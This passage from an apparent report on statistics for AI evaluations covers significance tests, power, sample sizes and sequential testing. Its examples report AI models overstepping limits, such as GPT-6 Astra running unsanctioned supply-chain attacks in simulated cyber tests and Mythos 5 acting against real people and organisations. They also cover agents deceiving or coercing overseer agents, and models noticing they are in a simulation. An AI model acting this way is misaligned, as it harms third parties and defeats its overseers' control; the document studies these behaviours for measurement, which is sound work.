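Counting also limits what a small test can show, however different the systems are. If one system never succeeds, this is the lowest score that the other needs for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 5%:

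| Attempts per system | Successes needed against zero | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not possible | 10% at best |
| 4 | 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 6 | 2.9% |

If two systems each make ten attempts and one never succeeds, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 8.7% when the other succeeds four times and 3.3% when it succeeds five times. Barnard's test is slightly less demanding and gives 4.2% for four successes against none. The number of successes needed to get below the usual 5% threshold hardly rises as the number of attempts grows, so for a rare capability the number of successes matters more than the number of attempts.

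A significant difference is harder to reach when the weaker system sometimes succeeds. GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times out of 10, so Mythos Preview would have needed 9 out of 10 for a significant result with Fisher's test.

A very large gap can be distinguished from chance with little data. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 1.1% with only two failed attempts by Sol, and 7.7% with one.

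### When both systems face the same tasks

Fisher's test ignores which tasks each system solved. If both systems attempt the same tasks, that information can make the comparison more precise, since neither system gets an easier set.

The exact McNemar test uses only the tasks on which the systems disagree, because a task that both solve, or that neither solves, doesn't favour either system. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. Five disagreements that all favour A have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. Six give 3.1%, so six is the minimum for a significant result at the 5% level. If one disagreement favours B, at least eight must favour A.

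In a hypothetical set of 20 tasks, system A solves 12 and system B solves 6. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 11%, but it doesn't account for how many tasks both systems solved. McNemar's test does, so its p-value can vary even when the total scores stay the same. It is 3.1% if A solved all six of B's tasks and six others, 14.6% if A alone solved nine tasks and B alone solved three, and 24% if they solved no tasks in common.

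A paired test needs both systems' results on each test case, so a published average isn't enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage cyber operations, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can help readers test an increase like this by publishing a table of results for each scenario.

Two systems' repeated attempts on a single network are unpaired. Mythos Preview's third attempt on The Last Ones is no more connected to GPT-5.5's third attempt than to GPT-5.5's seventh, so an unpaired test such as Fisher's, Barnard's or Boschloo's is appropriate for those results.

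When each system makes several attempts on each of several tasks, a permutation test can compare them task by task. Suppose A and B each make five attempts on each of six networks, and A's lead over B on the six is 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and −1 successes, for a total lead of 8. If the systems were equally good, the results on each network would be just as likely with A's and B's scores swapped. There are 2⁶, or 64, ways to swap or not swap the scores across the six networks. In eight of them, one system leads by at least 8 in total, so the p-value is 8/64, or 12.5%.

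If A had also led by one on the last network, only two of the 64 combinations would have been as extreme, giving a p-value of 3.1%. That is the lowest possible p-value with six networks. With five networks, the lowest is 6.3%, even if each system makes a thousand attempts on each network. With one network, such as The Last Ones, it is 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired results, usually with a positive correlation, so that questions that were hard for one system tended to be hard for the other. With few questions, all of the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true difference much less often than their stated confidence level. They recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation, because it can produce narrower intervals. An unpaired Bayesian interval, which ignores the correlation, also performed reasonably well and is easier to compute. The exact McNemar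 test, which tests whether there is a difference rather than estimating its size, needs no assumption about the correlation.

### Comparing incident counts from two deployments

A company that runs a model in two deployments may have only a handful of incidents, such as cases where the model acted outside its permissions. It can test whether the incident rates differ by taking the total number of incidents as given and calculating how they should divide between the deployments if the rates were equal.

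If incidents are independent and equally likely per task in both deployments, the probability that a given incident occurred in deployment A equals A's share of the traffic. With equal traffic, the incidents are again like a series of fair coin tosses. Six incidents in one deployment and none in the other give a p-value of 3.1%. Six against one gives 12.5%, so a single incident in the other deployment makes the difference no longer significant.

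A confidence interval for A's share of the incidents also gives one for the ratio of A's incident rate to B's. If A has six incidents and B has one, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for A's share runs from 42% to 99.6%. With equal traffic, A's incident rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 276 times B's.

The conclusion can change when the two deployments handle different numbers of tasks. If A handles 80% of the tasks, all six incidents would fall on A 26% of the time even if the deployments were equally safe. If A handles only 25%, three incidents on A and none on the other deployment would be significant, with a p-value of 1.6%.

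Running more tasks makes incidents easier to observe, but it doesn't make a given split of incidents between two systems stronger evidence of a difference. OpenAI cites a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If one model had six incidents and the other had one, the p-value would be almost the same with 54,000 tasks per model as with 500.

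Deciding what counts as one incident can matter more than choosing a statistical test. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took several unsanctioned actions toward the same goal. Such actions aren't independent, so if an evaluator counted six actions from one run as six incidents, the comparison would appear significant because of one event. It is safer to count runs with at least one incident. AISI made 122 runs in that exercise, across seven models and two ranges, so a comparison should also allow for how many runs each model had on each range.

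The test also assumes that both deployments have similar tasks and equally good monitoring. A deployment with better monitoring will report more incidents even if the model behaves identically in both.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026 AISI reported a much larger comparison, in which it put models in simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often they attacked targets outside the task's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

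A significance test needs the number of runs as well as the percentages. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios with five runs of each, which implies about 500 runs per model. Astra's 29.2% is exactly 146 of 500. Sol's 6.3% doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 500, since 31 would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%. A few of Sol's runs are probably missing, and 31 of 495 would fit.

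For 146 of 500 runs against 31 of 495, Fisher's p-value is far below one in a billion, and the Newcombe interval for the difference is 18 to 27 percentage points. Both figures assume the runs are independent, but five runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between Astra and Sol, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Suppose all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, so that Astra attacked in about 29 of the 100 scenarios and Sol in about 6, and that no scenario led both models to attack. The exact McNemar test would then have 29 disagreements in one direction and 6 in the other, for a p-value of about 0.01%.

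The same caution matters more for a smaller experiment in the report. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002%, but the runs come from only ten scenarios. If attacks fell in all ten, a permutation test by scenario would give 0.2%. But the totals would also fit a fall in only five scenarios and no change in the rest, which would give 6.3%. The added sentence probably helped, but the evidence is much weaker than the first p-value suggests.

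Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results from the same kind of evaluation for eight models. Astra's rate was 32% in 300 runs and Sol's was 7% in 500, close to the September figures. Two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had rates of 0.3% and 0% in 300 runs each. They differ by one run, with a Fisher p-value of 1, so this result gives no reason to rank one above the other.

Ruling out chance doesn't explain why Astra attacked more often. In 89% of its runs in the later evaluation, Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have contributed to Astra's higher attack rate, but can't say by how much. More runs of the same scenarios would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how much, if at all, this awareness mattered.

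The direction of the difference can also change with the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluation, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. These opposite gaps could both be far larger than chance would produce, because the two evaluations measured behaviour in different situations. A company deciding which model to deploy would need to know which evaluation is closer to its own use.

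## How many test cases does a confident comparison need?

The 20 attempts on The Last Ones were too few to show whether Claude Mythos Preview is a better attacker than GPT-5.5. An evaluator can calculate before a test how many attempts would be enough. The number depends mostly on the size of the difference between the systems' true success rates. If those rates were 60% and 30%, about 42 attempts per system would usually reveal the difference, but telling 1% from 0.5% would take thousands.

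### The sample-size formula

Suppose two systems with true success rates *a* and *b* each make *n* attempts, and let p̄ be the average of *a* and *b*. The observed difference varies between experiments, so *n* must be large enough for the difference to be significant in most of them.

1. If both systems had the success rate p̄, the observed difference would have a standard deviation of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/*n*). A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations.
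2. With true rates *a* and *b*, the observed difference is centred on *a* − *b* and has a standard deviation of √((*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))/*n*).
3. A normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of landing above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 80% power, the threshold in step 1 must therefore lie 0.84 of the standard deviations in step 2 below the true difference.

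The true difference must equal the sum of these two distances. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)))² / (*a* − *b*)²

For rates of 30% and 60%, p̄ is 45% and the two square roots are 0.704 and 0.671. The formula gives (1.380 + 0.564)²/0.09, or 42 attempts per system.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires 56 attempts per system. A significance level of 1% replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and requires 63, while a one-sided test at 5% uses 1.64 and requires 33.

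The true rates are the hardest inputs to supply, because the test is meant to measure them. It is usually better to enter the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as whether to release a model, than to estimate the rates from a pilot. Ten pilot attempts narrow each rate only to a range about 50 percentage points wide.

The formula relies on a normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is conservative, so it needs more attempts than the formula gives. A standard correction raises the requirement from 42 attempts to about 49. Boschloo's test needs fewer attempts than Fisher's.

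With ten attempts per model, as in AISI's test, there are 121 possible pairs of scores, and the power is the sum of the probabilities of the significant pairs. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, Fisher's test would detect the difference 12% of the time and Barnard's 25%. A non-significant result with so few attempts is therefore very weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

### Why there is no single minimum

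This table gives the attempts needed per system for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True success rates | Normal approximation | Fisher's exact test (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 | 25 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 49 |
| 1% and 10% | 100 | 121 |
| 45% and 55% | 392 | 412 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 | 2,515 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,673 | 5,065 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,057 | 50,979 |

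The number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many. A comparison also needs fewer attempts when both rates are close to zero, because results vary less there. Telling 1% from 10% takes about a quarter as many attempts as telling 45% from 55%, although the gaps are almost the same size.

In each of the last three rows, one system's success rate is twice the other's, and the two systems together would produce about 70 successes. An evaluator who expects five successes in total can't reliably detect a doubling, however many attempts it takes to produce them.

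Rules of thumb for test size depend on how large a difference the test must detect, which they leave unstated. Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969. Detecting a ten-point difference in the same evaluation would take only about 90.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Often the number of test cases is fixed. Evaluators can then use that number to calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with, say, 80% power. This helps them decide whether the test is worth running.

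Suppose GPT-5.5's true success rate on The Last Ones is 30%. With ten attempts per model, Fisher's test has 80% power only if Mythos Preview's true rate is about 95%, a difference of 65 points. By the normal approximation, the detectable difference is about 43 points with 20 attempts per model and about 19 points with 100.

Miller gives a version for two models that answer the same *n* questions, with *K* answers from each model to each question:

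minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*)/*n*)

Here ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question, while σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each model's score on a given question varies from one answer to the next. Collecting repeated answers to each question shrinks only the last two terms.

In his example of 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Both this example and the 969-question figure use 1/9 for ω², but his stated assumptions give 1/12. With 1/12, the minimum detectable effect falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, and the required number of questions is 727 instead of 969. His point about repeated sampling still holds, but even with unlimited answers, 198 questions could not detect an effect smaller than about 5.7 points,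 because more answers don't reduce the variation between questions.

### Power in published safety tests

Test suites for harmful responses can be far too small to compare models, even with hundreds of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight widely used suites. She assumed that one model gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%, then ran 8,000 simulations per suite to find how often a test would detect the improvement.

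| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (a Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight reached 80% power. Kaur calculates that reaching it would take about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test. (The second figure is slightly below the 4,673 in the earlier table because her formula uses the standard deviation from step 2 throughout.) The power figures in her audit match a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, SafetyBench's power would be about 47%.

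The audit measures only the size of the suites, since Kaur applied the same assumed harm rates to all of them. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither directly measures how often a model produces harmful text. Her results also depend heavily on those assumed rates. If the rate instead falls from 8% to 4%, half of the suites have adequate power. A suite that is too small to compare two models may still be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is low.

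A large study can also have low power for its individual comparisons. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether AI agents could persuade, deceive or coerce other agents, for instance into approving a request they should reject. The study compared approval rates with and without an instruction to use one of these three tactics, across 18 pairs of models and four settings, which gave 216 comparisons.

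In their power analysis, the smallest effect that a comparison on a single scenario could detect with 80% power was 40 percentage points with 40 usable runs per side, and 24 to 25 points with 100. These thresholds are high partly because the team divided the 5% significance level by 216 to avoid false alarms across so many tests. Without that correction, 40 runs per side could detect a difference of about 23 points.

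Pooling made the study much more sensitive. For each tactic, combining the model pairs and the three settings with an overseer reduced the minimum detectable effect to 2 points with 100 runs and 3 points with 40. Using all runs, the pooled effects of the instructions ranged from 6 points for coercion to 31 for deception. The study can therefore support a claim that deception works on these models in general, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether one particular model can deceive another in one setting.

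### Planning by simulation

Formulas become awkward when a study has several scenarios, repeated runs or an unusual test. Simulation can handle all of these, and it needs only four steps:

1. Choose plausible true success rates for both systems, including how much they vary between tasks.
2. Generate artificial results for the planned number of tasks and attempts.
3. Analyse them with the test planned for the real data.
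4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the test finds a difference.

Smith and colleagues based their power calculation on a small pilot, in which the overseer approved 4.8% of requests when there was no attempt to influence it. The pilot covered only one setting, so they increased its estimates of the variation between scenarios and between model pairs by half, in case other settings varied more. One of their analyses drops runs in which an agent doesn't follow its instructions, so they also assumed that only 40% of runs would remain in that analysis. A cyber evaluator could similarly allow for attempts cut short by infrastructure faults.

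Simulation is especially useful for paired comparisons, where the required sample depends on how often the systems disagree. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company that sponsored the study, compared chatbots with and without an added safety layer. They planned to test each chatbot on 197 conversations involving risk, so that McNemar's test could detect a difference about as large as the one between 50% and 60%.

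Their figure matches a formula that leaves out how often the two versions give different results. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 194 conversations if the results differed in 25% of them, and about 390 if they differed in 50%. The measured improvements were 26 and 59 points, so the shortfall in conversations probably didn't matter, but it could in a study of a smaller effect.

### Planning for a precise estimate

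An evaluator may care more about the size of a difference than about whether it is significant. In that case, the plan can aim for a confidence interval of a chosen width. To estimate a difference to within *w* either side, each system needs about this many attempts:

*n* = 1.96² × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))/*w*²

If the true rates are 30% and 60%, an interval of ±15 points requires 77 attempts per system, and one of ±10 points requires 173. An evaluator who doesn't know the rates can assume 50% for both, which gives the largest possible requirement, 193 attempts per system for ±10 points.

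Estimating the difference between systems precisely usually takes more data than a significance test, but the result is informative even when the systems turn out to be similar. An interval from −10 to 10 points rules out a large difference, which a non-significant result from ten attempts can't do.

### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

When power is low, a statistically significant result can also greatly exaggerate the difference between two systems. Suppose their true success rates are 45% and 55%, a gap of 10 points, and each makes 20 attempts. By the normal approximation, the observed gap must be at least about 31 points to be significant. Scores move in steps of five points, so the winner usually needs a lead of seven successes, or 35 points.

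The true gap is 10 points, so every significant result shows a gap at least three times as large. The better system has a 7.5% chance of leading by seven or more cases. When it does, its average lead is about 40 points, four times the true gap. The worse system has a 0.3% chance of leading by as much, so about one in 23 of these large leads goes to the worse system.

With 392 attempts each, the significance threshold falls to 7 points and significant gaps average about 11 points, close to the true gap. The exaggeration therefore comes from low power, and no significance test removes it.

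The Last Ones was a test of this kind. With ten attempts per model, an observed gap of less than 50 points can't be significant under Fisher's test. If the true gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were 30 points, any significant result would have overstated it by at least 20 points.

The problem gets worse if evaluators publish only significant differences, because those are mostly overestimates. A follow-up study planned around one of them would also be too small. Someone who planned for the 40-point gap would make about 25 attempts per system, but detecting the true gap takes about 400. Publishing every planned comparison, with its interval and minimum detectable effect, makes this mistake less likely.

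### The trouble with checking early

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is significant can save time when each attempt takes a day or more, but it leads to more false alarms. In a large test, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and checking at ten points raises it to about 19%. Each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant difference, and an evaluator who stops there never collects the later data that might have reversed it.

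Group sequential tests solve this by making each check stricter. The evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance, and Pocock's method, from 1977, applies the same threshold at each one. With five checks, the evaluator declares a difference only if the p-value is below about 1.6%, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. Keeping 80% power raises the maximum sample by about 23% compared with a single-check test, from 42 attempts per system to 52. If the difference between the systems is large, the test will usually end well before then.

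*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to AI benchmarks. Its rules can end a test when a difference is significant, when it is too small to matter, or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. The last two rules are useful in safety work, where evaluators tend to plan only for finding a difference and may otherwise keep testing long after the answer is clear.

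### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a statistical test that lets evaluators check the results after every attempt. It decides between two possible success rates by tracking how much better one fits the results than the other.

Suppose earlier models succeeded in 10% of attempts at a task, and evaluators would consider a new model dangerous if it succeeded in 50%. The running likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 5, because a success is five times as likely at a 50% success rate as at a 10% rate. Each failure multiplies it by 5/9, or about 0.56, because a failure has a probability of 50% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one.

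To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the evaluator stops and accepts the 50% rate when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. If it falls to 1/19, or about 0.053, the evaluator stops and accepts the 10% rate. One possible sequence looks like this:

| Attempt | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.56 |
| 2 | Success | 2.8 |
| 3 | Failure | 1.5 |
| 4 | Success | 7.7 |
| 5 | Success | 38.6 |

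The test stops after the fifth attempt and accepts the 50% rate. The soonest it could stop is after two successes in a row, which bring the ratio to 25, or six failures in a row, which bring it to 0.029.

Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences shows that each kind of error occurs about 3% of the time. The test takes 6.5 attempts on average if the true rate is 50% and 8.6 if it is 10%. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 13 to keep both error rates below 5%. Stopping early saves attempts only if they run one after another, since attempts that run at the same time all finish together.

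At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per attempt on Zero Energy, two successes in a row would have taken under four days and been enough to choose between success rates of 10% and 50%. But they would have estimated the rate poorly, with a Wilson interval from 34% to 100%. Stopping early also exaggerates the success rate. For example, a system with a true rate of 50% has a 25% chance of succeeding on its first two attempts, which would give it an observed rate of 100%.

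Wald's test also always ends in favor of one of the two rates, even if neither is right. It takes longest when the true rate lies between them, at around 27%. The evaluator should therefore set the two rates at the edges of a range in which either answer would be acceptable.

To compare two systems whose success rates are both unknown, Wald paired their attempts and counted only the pairs in which one system succeeded and the other failed. If the true rates are 50% and 10%, the better system wins 90% of these pairs, while equal systems would each win half. Each win for the better system therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each loss multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Six wins in a row are enough to push the ratio past 19.

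A sequential test that compares the two systems on pairs of attempts, one from each system, takes about 17 pairs on average when their success rates are 50% and 10%. A fixed one-sided test with the same 5% limits on errors takes about 26 attempts per system. If both systems succeed only 10% of the time, most pairs are two failures, which don't help show which system is better, and the sequential test takes about 36 pairs. Sequential testing saves the most attempts when one system is much better, and it can need more attempts than a fixed test when both rarely succeed.

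### Intervals that allow constant checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as an ordinary significance test. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the interval's coverage holds if the number of questions is chosen in advance, but may fail if the results determine when to stop. The paper instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one computed after each result. In at least 95% of experiments, every interval in the series contains the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason.

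An evaluator can build a simple confidence sequence for one system's success rate by checking each candidate rate against the observed score. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, each of the *n* + 1 possible scores on *n* test cases has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The evaluator divides this by the probability of the observed score under the candidate rate. If the candidate is the true rate, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The interval therefore keeps only the candidates whose ratio has stayed below 20.

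After 3 successes in 10 attempts, 1/(*n* + 1) is 1/11, or 9.1%. A true rate of 30% would produce this score 26.7% of the time, so the ratio is 0.34 and 30% stays in the interval. A true rate of 75% would produce it only 0.31% of the time, so the ratio is 29 and 75% is ruled out. Using only the ratio at the tenth attempt, the interval runs from 3.7% to 73%. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 11% to 60%, so being allowed to stop at any time widens the interval by about 20 percentage points.

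That is a lot of extra width for a test of ten attempts, and an evaluator who can commit to a fixed number of attempts should probably do so. The extra width is more worthwhile in a long test whose end depends on the results. *CELEUS* (2026) notes that many methods for choosing a smaller set of test questions lack this protection, so their intervals may fail when evaluators watch them and stop at a convenient moment.

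### How much early stopping has saved

The largest measured savings come from large benchmarks. Arviv and colleagues applied their method to results from 206 models that process images and text, on a leaderboard of 31 benchmarks. Stopping once the 95% interval narrowed to 2.5 points either side of the score cut the amount of evaluation by 80%. A different rule, which stopped when more data had little effect on the interval's width, cut it by 44% and widened the interval by only 0.13 points. They checked results in batches of 100 and relied on the normal approximation, so their method would need changes to suit a test of ten attempts.

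AISI's optstop software ends evaluations early. It stops testing an individual question, or a whole set, once the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). Pilditch tested it on nine evaluations with about 200 questions and ten runs of each. He let every evaluation finish and recorded where the software would have stopped. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and between 59% and 84% for pass-or-fail scoring. The score at the stopping point differed from the final score by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

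These savings depend on how many runs were originally planned. A plan of 2,000 runs leaves plenty of room to stop early. But when the success rate is near 50%, a 95% interval five points wide requires about 1,500 independent attempts, so a rule that stops testing only once the interval is that narrow would never end a ten-attempt test early.

This kind of rule may stop testing just before the first success when successes are rare, because repeated failures quickly narrow the system's credible interval. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The lowest success rate in the nine evaluations was about 5%, so none of them triggered this safeguard. Pilditch tested it separately.

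He also argues that Bayesian conclusions stay valid whatever the reason for stopping, because they depend only on the prior and the data. This is true of the probabilities themselves, but the intervals may still contain the true value less often than stated. In one of his simulations of pass-or-fail results, 94% credible intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. He attributes this to small samples and says the software guarantees a narrow interval, not a particular level of coverage. For a decision that depends on a safety threshold, a method with guaranteed coverage is safer.

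### Choosing tasks that tell the systems apart

Another way to save attempts is to choose better tasks. A task that a system almost always passes, or almost always fails, reveals little about its ability. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, makes this precise. It gives each task a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In the common two-parameter model, a system with success probability *P* on a task provides this much information about its ability:

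information = discrimination² × *P*(1 − *P*)

A task provides the most information when *P*, its chance of success, is 50%. At the same discrimination, it provides about 25 times as much as a task with a 99% chance.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this to select questions during a test. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that is most informative at that level, so stronger models get harder questions. It stops after a set number of questions. Pilditch cites a related system by Li and colleagues that needed up to 90% fewer questions.

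A fixed selection is simpler. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how to choose a small set of informative questions before testing starts and give the same set to every model. The set may suit some models poorly and measure them less accurately, but because both systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can use a paired test.

Both approaches need estimates of each task's difficulty and discrimination, which come from the results of many earlier models. Pilditch points out that new benchmarks and safety-critical tests may not have these estimates. A new cyber range has none, and an evaluator with only one or two ranges has too few to select from. Adaptive selection is more plausible for AISI's larger suite of short cyber tasks. An evaluator could skip the tasks that every recent model solves and spend the time on harder ones, although the resulting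 score would no longer be an average over the whole suite.

Even with a large set of tasks, shortening a benchmark saves less testing when the systems perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, concludes that comparing two close models may require almost the full benchmark. It also notes that methods with a fixed budget move tests from one model to another without reducing the total.

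## Is it better to add attempts or add tasks?

An evaluator who can make 100 more attempts could make them all at one task, or make one at each of 100 new tasks. Adding new tasks is better for a claim about a whole class of tasks, such as attacks on small company networks, while adding attempts at existing tasks is better for a claim about the exact tasks in the test.

### Two sources of variation

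Suppose an evaluator picks *M* tasks at random from a class and makes *N* attempts at each. The system's true success rate differs from task to task, with mean μ and variance τ². The evaluator estimates μ by averaging the observed success rates, and the variance of that average comes from two places:

1. On a task with true rate *p*, the observed rate varies around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Let ν stand for the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across tasks, which equals μ(1 − μ) − τ².
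2. The true rate itself varies around μ with variance τ². The two variances add up, so one task's observed rate has variance τ² + ν/*N*.
3. Averaging *M* independent tasks divides this by *M*.

variance of the mean = τ²/*M* + ν/(*MN*)

More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. Take a mean success rate of 0.3 and a between-task variance of 0.10, which makes ν equal to 0.21 − 0.10, or 0.11. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

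| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |

One attempt at each of 20 tasks gives a more precise estimate than any number of attempts at five tasks. A hundred attempts at one task give about as precise an estimate as one attempt at each of two tasks.

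These values are realistic for at least one system. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on a benchmark of 500 software problems. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. Because the tasks stayed the same, that variation is attempt noise. This puts ν at about 0.11 and leaves about 0.11 for τ².

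For a fixed total number of attempts, the second term of the variance is the same however the evaluator divides them among tasks. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) uses this to show that the most precise design is one attempt at each new variant of a task. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by only two-thirds.

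The usual mistake is to pool all the attempts and treat them as independent tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but pooling the 400 results gave 2.5. Adding more attempts reduced the pooled figure further, even though the test still had only 20 tasks.

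### When a new task costs far more than an attempt

The case for one attempt per task assumes that new tasks are free. If building a task costs *c* times as much as one attempt, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from about this many attempts per task:

*N* = √(*c* × ν/τ²)

With the values above, about ten attempts per task are justified if a task costs as much as 100 attempts, and about 33 if it costs as much as 1,000. At AISI's $85 per attempt, 1,000 attempts cost $85,000, and five months of expert work on a network could easily cost more. Ten attempts per network is therefore not excessive, even for an evaluator who is mainly interested in other networks.

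The formula needs an estimate of τ². *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code-writing models, recommends a pilot with two or three runs of each problem. But a pilot on a handful of tasks would give only a rough estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of trials that assign treatments to whole groups of people. The pilots in those simulations were usually too small to measure how similar the members of a group were.

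### When more attempts are the right purchase

If the claim concerns only the tasks in the test, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty and the τ²/*M* term disappears. In the five-task example, the standard error is then 15 percentage points with one attempt per task, 5 points with ten attempts and 1.5 points with a hundred.

The evaluator can do better by giving more attempts to tasks with less predictable results. The best allocation is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the task's success rate, so a task with a 50% success rate should get about five times as many attempts as one with a 99% rate. The true rates are unknown, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a pilot on every task to decide how to allocate the remaining attempts. This could miss rare capabilities. If both pilot attempts at a task fail, its results look perfectly predictable, and a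 simple version of the rule would give it no more attempts, even if a first success there is what the evaluator most needs to know about.

Another option is to repeat only some of the tasks, which takes fewer runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which 880 coding tasks were to be run five times each. You can't tell from one run per task whether the other four would agree, so the proposed design runs every task once and then repeats 220 chosen at random. That takes 1,100 runs instead of 4,400.

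Some evaluators try to remove attempt noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Miller advises against this because it changes the system under test and can turn attempt noise into variation between tasks. In his example with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero triples the between-task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. Zero temperature also may not remove the noise, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied from run to run.

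More attempts also help show whether a system can ever succeed at a particular task. If its true success rate is 5%, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. But to find out whether the system can succeed at any task of a certain kind, it is better to spread the attempts across tasks. Suppose a system has a 20% success rate on half of all networks and no chance on the rest. Ten attempts at one randomly chosen network would produce at least one success 45% of the time, compared with 65% for one attempt at each of ten randomly chosen networks.

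### A test with one network

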